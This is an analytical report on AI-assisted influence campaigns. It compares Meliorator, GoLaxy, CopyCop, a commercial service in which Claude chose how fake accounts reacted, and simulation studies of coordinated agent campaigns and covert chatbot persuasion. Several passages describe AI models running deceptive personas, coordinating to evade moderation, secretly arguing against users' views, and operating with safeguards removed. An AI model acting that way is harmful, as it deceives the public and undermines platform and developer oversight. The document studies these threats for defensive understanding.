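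An operator first chose a type of persona in a control panel called Brigadir. The software filled in whatever the operator left blank, such as the persona's location, politics and life story, and labeled the result a "soul". A second program, Taras, then registered the soul on X, using an IP address in the country where the persona supposedly lived. X emailed a verification code to the operators' own mail server, where another program read the code and submitted it automatically.

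Once an account was live, the operator gave it "thoughts", which were ready-made sequences of actions such as liking, reposting or commenting on other people's posts. One sequence could direct a whole group of accounts. Accounts with full profiles did most of the posting, while those with little more than a user name mainly liked posts. The most convincing accounts drew on data collected by a web crawler, gained followers through constant activity and repeated what the other accounts said.

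Meliorator could obtain accounts, build personas, and write and publish posts with ordinary automation. The agencies call it "AI-enhanced", and AI did generate the profile photos. The software could also choose a message's topic and framing to suit the persona, but the description doesn't show a model reading a conversation and deciding what to do next. Meliorator could answer direct messages but generally didn't, because that would have required responding in real time. Such replies would now be among the easier parts of the job for a language model.

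The network was about as large as IntelEye's. In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced a search of 968 accounts, and X suspended those it had not already removed. In late 2023, one of the 968 accounts, supposedly run by a Minneapolis resident, had posted a video of Vladimir Putin talking about land that Russia had "given" to Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania.

Meliorator also took a long time to build. RT's deputy editor-in-chief organized its development, and the developers began buying infrastructure in April 2022. In early 2023 an FSB officer set up a private intelligence organization to use the accounts, with the Kremlin's approval and money. By June 2024 the software still worked only on X, although its code already contained references to Facebook and Instagram.

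### Half a million accounts in storage

Meliorator shows that a program can register accounts without an AI agent. Meta's August 2026 threat report describes a much larger case, in which an operation in Pakistan had created about 575,000 accounts in bulk, most of them dormant. Meta believes the operation was probably storing them as "pre-aged inventory", to be used once they were old enough to look less suspicious. Meta filed the case under fraud, and scammers could use such a stockpile as easily as propagandists could.

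The stockpile was more than 57 times as large as the batch of 10,000 accounts that IntelEye says it bought. Meta had yet to see attackers use agentic AI extensively, so it evidently did not think that agents had produced more than half a million accounts on its own platforms.

Agents may well have opened thousands of accounts in 2026, as claimed, but the number of accounts is not evidence that they did. A script can fill in the same registration form thousands of times, with less computation than a model that has to read the page on each attempt. Better evidence would be a record of the software handling something its programmers had not foreseen, such as a redesigned form or an unfamiliar security question.

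### A service in which Claude made the choices

Ordinary software can open accounts and post from them, but somebody has to decide in advance what it will do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the earliest well-documented case of a language model making those decisions. A commercial operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, and gave each account a persona with its own political leanings. Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts, based on the account's persona and the client's aims.

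If the decision was to comment, Claude wrote the comment in the appropriate language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting images. Anthropic described this as semi-autonomous and called it the most novel case of misuse in the report.

The model's ability to decide that an account should ignore a post is the most telling detail, because a fixed script would publish whatever the model wrote. Anthropic could see these decisions in its own records, so this case is better evidence of a model controlling fake accounts than anything public about IntelEye, where the only evidence that the agents were autonomous is Maor Sellek's word.

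The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. None of their posts went viral, and the operator does not seem to have wanted them to. The strategy was to promote moderate political views through long, steady contact. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm a link to any government.

People found the clients, set the political goals and built the system that connected Claude to the accounts. Anthropic does not explain where the accounts came from, and it does not report that Claude changed a campaign's message after seeing how readers responded. Such a change would be good evidence for level three on Schroeder and colleagues' scale.

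This case is evidence against the newspaper's description of the campaigns as "first-of-their-kind" if that means they were the first to let a model decide what fake accounts do. It is weaker evidence if that means they were the first to automate every stage.

### What the GoLaxy documents describe

GoLaxy, a Beijing company, is the only earlier candidate that reportedly used a Chinese model. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist now at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be the company's internal documents. Goldstein studied them with Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was very skeptical at first, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*.

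According to Lawfare, a law and national security site, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. DeepSeek reportedly powered the personas. A system called "GoPro" spread the content across social media, according to Defense One (2025). The files also contained dossiers on 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

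GoLaxy's system, as described, went further than Meliorator. An operator of the Russian software chose from a set of persona types, whereas GoLaxy's system was supposed to tailor a persona to an individual target. Benson was most surprised by how well the personas could adapt. If they did so by themselves, GoLaxy would have had something close to the 2026 agents at least a year earlier, running on a Chinese model.

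But a description of a product doesn't prove that it worked. Hanan claimed 30,000 profiles, but reporters who looked for them found 2,000, and the leaked documents include no live demonstration like the one with the emu. The Record does not give the number of fake accounts, quote any of their posts or explain how the company got the accounts. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) states only that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" its campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The dossiers on Americans show whom the company was interested in, but do not establish that it ran a campaign against them.

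One of the operations concerned protests in Hong Kong in 2020, three years before DeepSeek was founded. Whatever GoLaxy did there, it could not have used DeepSeek agents.

GoLaxy had nearly 1,000 employees, and it is also unclear whether they were writing software, selling it or running personas by hand. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, and researchers say the documents show it worked with intelligence, party and military bodies. There is no public confirmation that the government controls it directly. GoLaxy denied the allegations when The New York Times asked about them, while Goldstein watched pages disappear from the company's website, including a whole section on government relationships.

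Vanderbilt has released the archive that Goldstein and Benson present in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so outsiders can now examine it. If the documents turn out to describe a working system, GoLaxy could be a counterexample to the newspaper's headline, though not to the officials' statement.

### Uncensored models on private servers

Kyle Chan was concerned that nobody can cut off an operator who runs an open model privately. A Russian network was probably already running open models this way in 2025. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identified two modified versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, that the network was likely using to write articles. Both were "uncensored", meaning that somebody had removed their safeguards. They had 8 billion parameters, which made them small enough to run on a good gaming computer.

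CopyCop is another name for Storm-1516, the group that researchers connected to the fake video about James Talarico. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates its websites with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the computers that run the models.

The network created more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets. Its operators register the addresses in batches, then leave each site idle or fill it with real news stories that a model has rewritten, until they need somewhere to publish a fabricated story. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or come up on social media. The other 29 had published only recycled news.

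People prepared the most important stories, while the model wrote filler articles that made the fake newspapers look active. Dougan and the think tank were the likely source of the fake investigations and interviews, which pro-Russian influencers spread. Recorded Future reported in an earlier study, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*, that the network had begun to gain traction when it posted targeted material made by people alongside the AI-generated articles.

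CopyCop is a good precedent for running an open model without safeguards and beyond its developer's control. Recorded Future listed the switch to privately run models among the network's "marginal improvements", along with keeping spare copies of its websites. CopyCop had few social media accounts of its own, so it is a poor precedent for agents that open accounts and argue with strangers.

### The six stages compared

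The table compares the five main candidates with the 2026 campaigns as officials and the Times described them. "Software" means programs that follow set routines. The entries for AIMS and GoLaxy rely partly on the companies' own claims.

| System | Planning | Obtaining accounts | Building personas | Producing content | Posting and replying | Coordinating and adjusting | Privately run open model? |
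|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS (shown in 2022) | People | Partly software | Software, with stolen photos | AI, from keywords people typed | Software, with one operator per 300 profiles | People | Unknown |
| Meliorator (2022–24) | People | Software | Software, from a type people chose | Software; AI's share unknown | Software; usually avoided direct messages | Software directed groups; adjusting unknown | Unknown |
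| Service built on Claude (2025) | People | Unknown | People and Claude | Claude | Claude chose the reaction | Claude timed reactions; the rest unknown | No |
| GoLaxy (leaked 2025) | Software profiled targets; who set goals unknown | Unknown | AI | AI | Software spread posts; AI's share unknown | Said to adapt; unverified | Unknown; used DeepSeek |
| CopyCop (2025) | People | Websites registered in batches; method unknown | Fake news outlets; method unknown | AI for filler, people for key stories | Websites, then influencers | People | Very probably |
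| 2026 campaigns, as described | No sign that agents did it | Agents; bought in IntelEye's case | Agents, apparently | Agents | Agents | Agents | Open Chinese models, probably run privately |

The 2026 campaigns stand out least in their planning. No system in the table clearly chose its own cause or audience. In 2026, Anthropic noticed something similar among hackers, who still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results even when agents carried out most of an attack.

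At the other stages, the 2026 campaigns reportedly combined abilities that earlier systems had only in part. Meliorator opened and ran accounts, but followed routines that people had written. In 2025 an operator used Claude to choose what accounts should do, but Claude's developer could monitor this and eventually banned the operator. CopyCop used models that no developer could monitor or shut off, but only to rewrite news. According to the officials and the Times, the 2026 agents obtained, ran and coordinated the accounts, using models that only their operators could switch off. None of the earlier systems is known to have done all of this, though too little is known about GoLaxy to compare it.

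### A new kind of operation or a new combination

One reason to call the 2026 campaigns a new kind of operation is that people used to connect the parts. Somebody using AIMS had to choose the keywords and the avatars that would post the result, and somebody using Meliorator had to pick a scenario and apply it to a group of accounts. These jobs are small, but together they determine how many campaigns a team can run at once. If agents took them over, an operator could start another campaign without hiring anyone.

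Agents may also remove much of the engineering. RT's developers had to write code for X's verification system, and after two years they had not finished extending the software to other platforms. The 2026 agents reportedly worked on four platforms. In principle, an agent that can read a page and click on it doesn't need separate code for every site. This would let a company with a handful of employees build a system like Meliorator. Phone checks and blocked addresses would still be obstacles, as IntelEye's roughly 9,000 useless accounts suggest.

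Every component of the 2026 campaigns had a precedent, and most had several. In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, a paper for a European research centre on hybrid threats, Hanhijärvi (2026) concluded that networks linked to China and Russia had used AI since at least 2022 to boost their existing tactics. Hanhijärvi stopped collecting data in September 2025, so the paper cannot rule out a sharp change the following year, but it describes the trend that the 2026 campaigns would have continued.

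Other operators were building similar systems at about the same time. Anthropic described the platform of the Turkish company that targeted Malaysia as covering every stage of an influence operation. The platform automatically renewed its fake accounts' cookies and internet addresses, and it let the user set how many artificial views each politician should receive. A French advertising agency used a single Claude account to supply about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, while more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Because several groups combined the same parts within about a year, it is hard to say who was first, and the answer matters less.

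In July 2024 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, had already called the action against Meliorator "a first in disrupting a Russian-sponsored Generative AI-enhanced social media bot farm". This was probably accurate, because so few cases could meet all of those conditions at once. The conditions in the officials' 2026 statement narrow its claim in much the same way. The newspaper's phrase has no such conditions, so AIMS, Meliorator and the service built on Claude are also candidates for "first".

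The combination could still matter a great deal in practice, even if no part of it was new. How new it was depends largely on whether the 2026 software made its own choices. If it followed set routines and used a model for the wording, it worked like Meliorator, but with better prose and a free model. If the agents decided which posts to answer and how the other accounts should respond, the closest precedent is the service built on Claude, and the 2026 campaigns went well beyond it.

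The FBI and its partners published 14 pages on the Meliorator software, including the names of its components, parts of its code and the addresses of its servers. Officials have released nothing comparable about the agents of 2026.

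## What experiments show about speed, scale and independence

Experiments can show whether agents are capable of what the officials described, even without a technical description of the 2026 agents. Researchers can also run the same simulated events with and without a campaign and compare the results, which nobody can do with a real campaign.

### Ten agents and a hashtag

The officials said that agents coordinated the accounts' messages. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could coordinate without human guidance. The researchers put 50 AI agents on a simulated social network resembling X. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts. Half of those 40 sympathized with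 the campaign and half opposed it.

In each of 50 rounds, the agents saw recommended posts and chose whether to post, comment, re-share or follow someone. The researchers ran three versions. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal, and in the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and each proposed tactics, which another agent combined into a shared plan.

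| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Agreed on tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to each other's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Giving the agents a list of their teammates produced most of the coordination within the group. The agents boosted posts that their teammates had already boosted. So an operator might not need a person, or even an elaborate program, to coordinate what fake accounts say. In the third version, the agents also changed their tactics after seeing how their posts had performed, which shows some of the adaptation that separates level three from level two on the scale proposed by Schroeder and colleagues.

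But the coordination was easy to spot. On a measure of similarity where 1 means nearly identical text, the campaign agents' posts averaged about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users' posts. Mapping the re-shares would also have revealed ten accounts that mostly promoted one another. Kyle Crichton told the Times that agents can blend in, but these did not, perhaps because nobody had told them to. The experiment was small, with three runs of each version, and the public consisted of language models.

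### A campaign with 1,000 operators

*IO Factory* covers much more of a campaign. In its main experiments, 1,000 agents called operators tried to influence 10,000 simulated civilians. The operators studied the population, designed messages, established a presence on the network, posted, and amplified their posts. A separate AI manager read summaries of their progress and sent them private guidance, but it could not post. The language model was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google.

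Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for an opinion, such as trust in Russia. When a civilian encountered a post, a language model assessed whether it was relevant, which direction it would move the score and how persuasive it was. A formula then multiplied the persuasiveness by the model's confidence, the civilian's trust in the source, an update rate set by the researchers, and weights for the individual and for repeated exposure.

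Suppose, as an invented example, that persuasiveness is 0.6, confidence 0.8, trust 0.5, the update rate 0.1 and the other weights 1. The civilian's score then moves by 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.024 points. A post from a source the civilian does not trust at all has no effect.

The researchers paired every run with another that had the same civilians but no operators or manager. The campaign's effect, or "lift", is the difference between the two runs. If trust in Russia rose by 0.20 points with the campaign and 0.07 without it, the lift would be 0.13.

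In one campaign, the operators promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. Across 13 pairs of runs, the lift was 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.132 for support for eating insects. A separate campaign to reduce trust in public institutions had a lift of 0.336. All three results were statistically significant, though small on a ten-point scale. The team also completed a run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, so a network ten times the size of IntelEye's working one is technically possible, at least in a simulation.

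The size of the lift is weak evidence of how real people would respond, because it depends on the formula. A higher update rate would have made the same posts look more effective. The researchers wrote that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". The experiment also had one operator for every ten civilians, a ratio that would require a million fake accounts in a country with 10 million social media users.

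The simulation is better evidence about which stages agents can handle. Its agents did much of the planning, which the Times report hardly mentions, although people had chosen the opinions to change. Accounts were far easier to get than in reality, because the simulator started every operator with a working one. IntelEye's agents had about 1,000 working accounts out of 10,000. The researchers also left platform moderation for future work.

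The agents were also less independent than the long list of stages suggests. A conventional program controlled when each phase could end and which actions were allowed in it. An operator chose from those actions, and the program checked the choice before carrying it out. Such a system could run a campaign with little human attention, but this would be partly due to the rules that engineers had written.

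### Tests with moderators and opponents

Anthropic made its test harder by including obstacles that *IO Factory* left out. Its models had to run campaigns on simulated platforms where moderators intervened and other users pushed back, according to the summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns*. The two tasks were to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and to find and inflame divisions within a country. Each task had 70 criteria for success.

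Anthropic used versions of its models with reduced safety training to measure what they could do if they did not refuse:

| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported that the models Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had completed more than half the tasks but would still need "substantial human direction". Mythos Preview's weaknesses included managing personas and networks of accounts, and coordinating the delivery of content. These tasks are similar to those that agents reportedly did in the 2026 campaigns.

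The officials could still be right despite these results. An agent can take part in every stage of a campaign but open accounts, post and coordinate so badly that it meets few of Anthropic's criteria, and the Times called the campaigns crude. Operators may also have written software to make up for their agents' weaknesses, and Anthropic tested its own models, not the Chinese ones. But the test makes it less likely that agents were running a skilful campaign alone in the first half of 2026, when the Iranian accounts were active.

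Models improved over the following months. Anthropic found that Opus 5 without its safety training was still "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation" on an updated version of the test. By 1 September, however, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, according to its *System Card* (2026). The company called this result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared saturated, meaning it was so easy that it no longer measured how capable the model was.

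With its usual safeguards in place, Mythos Preview refused both campaigns from the start. The tests therefore support the officials' emphasis on disabled safeguards.

### How many people a campaign needs

Arithmetic shows where agents save labour. Suppose an operator wants each of 1,000 fake accounts to post five comments a day, or 5,000 in total. The times below are assumptions, not measurements from a real campaign.

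A person who writes and posts one comment a minute can produce 480 in an eight-hour day, so the campaign needs about ten people. If a chatbot writes the comments and a person takes 30 seconds to post each one, the campaign needs about five.

Even if agents post the comments too, people still have to supply accounts, set the campaign's aims and replace accounts that platforms remove. If platforms removed 20 accounts a day and each took five minutes to replace, that work would take 100 minutes. Another hour for checking results and adjusting instructions would bring the total to 160 minutes, or a third of one person's working day.

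| Division of work | Human time per comment | Staff for 5,000 comments a day |
|---|---|---|
| People write and post | 60 seconds | About 10 |
| A chatbot writes, people post | 30 seconds | About 5 |
| Agents write and post, people manage accounts and aims | About 2 seconds | A third of one person |

The middle column is what Meta meant by human intervention "per unit of output". The last column falls with it only because the number of comments stays fixed. An operator could use the saved time to post more. The officials and researchers cited by Frenkel and colleagues described campaigns with "minimal human interaction", which sounds more like a claim about total human intervention.

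The result depends heavily on how many accounts survive. If platforms removed 200 a day instead of 20, replacing them would take more than two full-time people. Registering new accounts automatically or buying them in bulk would eliminate most of that work. A platform can therefore make an agent-run campaign more expensive by removing accounts, even if it can't recognize machine-written comments.

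Writing speed is a less serious obstacle. Posting 5,000 comments in a day means writing one every 17 seconds, which a small model on one computer could plausibly do. Agents have a greater advantage in conversation. Each of the ten people in the first example would be running 100 accounts and could not answer dozens of strangers at once, whereas agents could do so within minutes, even at night. The officials' claim about speed and scale is therefore easy to believe with regard to output, even for a fairly small campaign.

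### Output and influence

DiResta expects AI to raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open how they will affect opinion. The labour calculation supports the prediction about quantity. It can't show whether the campaigns will be better or change opinion, because it measures only the operator's time, and the operator spends two seconds on a comment however many people read it.

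In real campaigns, the number of posts is only loosely connected to how many people see them. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The same tool had produced both at about the same time, so the difference must have come from something else, such as the account that posted them, the platform's recommendations or luck. Posting more gives an operator more chances to reach a large audience, but most posts may still fail.

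A campaign can also succeed without persuading anyone. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University measured how Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the fake James Talarico video, affected conversation about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy (*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They followed 11 false stories accusing him of corruption, including one that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery.

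Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could count posts on X that contained both words and attribute them to the story. Each story accounted for an average of 8 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared. Linvill thinks this was the aim, since politicians may respond to what people seem to be talking about even if few have changed their minds.

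*IO Factory* also found that the number of posts on a topic did not match the change in belief. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by almost the same amount, but the civilians wrote roughly three times as many posts about Russia as about insects. Storm-1516 got its results by passing stories through influencers who already had followers. It is unclear whether agents with new accounts and few followers could do as well.

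### What AI can do in a conversation

AI models can be very persuasive when people agree to talk to them about politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuaders, including professional political canvassers, and found that the models changed political attitudes more. The main analysis covered 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people.

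Discussing an issue with an AI model persuades people more than reading a message it wrote. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), some participants in the UK read a 200-word message written by an AI model, while others discussed the issue with the model. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message for one model and 52 percent more for another, a difference of about three points on a 100-point scale of agreement. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with one model remained.

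Conversations can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to a persuasive AI model made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so a change in opinion is a poor guide to a change in behaviour. The researchers noted that this kind of engagement might be hard to get outside a paid survey.

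In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much of the persuasive effect remains in everyday use. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

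Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that if the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden arguments would have shifted about 1 percent of votes, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent.

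One reason was that the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the arguments. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, yet their opinions did not change more.

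Some of the chatbots ran on DeepSeek V3.2, from the Chinese developer whose models IntelEye used. In a separate survey experiment, one conversation with that model shifted opinions on the same policy by 0.56 standard deviations. The model could persuade people who had agreed to talk about the policy, but a passing remark in a conversation about something else had very little effect.

### From a conversation to a feed

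Persuading people is harder for a fake account than for a chatbot in a paid experiment. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read every message and usually stay until the end. Someone scrolling through Instagram may read half a sentence, or miss the comment because the platform never displayed it. A comment also leaves little room for an argument. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the hidden arguments had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open ones, and even 54 words is long for a social media comment.

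The source of an argument also matters. People in that study had used the chatbot for a month before it began arguing with them, while a fake account is usually a stranger. Readers may become suspicious of a stranger who seems too eager. Even with the familiar chatbot, people who received the hidden arguments were more likely to consider it biased and less willing to keep using it.

Fake accounts have some advantages over chatbots. An agent can search for people who are already arguing about the economy, while a chatbot has to wait for its user to mention it. Many accounts can also make a fringe opinion look popular, and everyone who reads the thread can see their comments. One-to-one experiments don't measure these effects. Their participants also generally know they are talking to a machine, whereas readers of a fake account are supposed to think it is a person, which could make the message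 more or less convincing.

The large effects found in paid conversations are not a sound basis for estimating influence on the roughly 80,000 followers of the Iranian accounts. The result for hidden persuasion gives better reason not to assume that exposure equals influence, but it comes from a private assistant, not a crowd of strangers. A closer test would randomly vary whether people saw comments from coordinated agents in a realistic feed, then measure their opinions several weeks later. Researchers could run it with volunteers on a closed copy of a social network and tell them afterwards which accounts had been fake.
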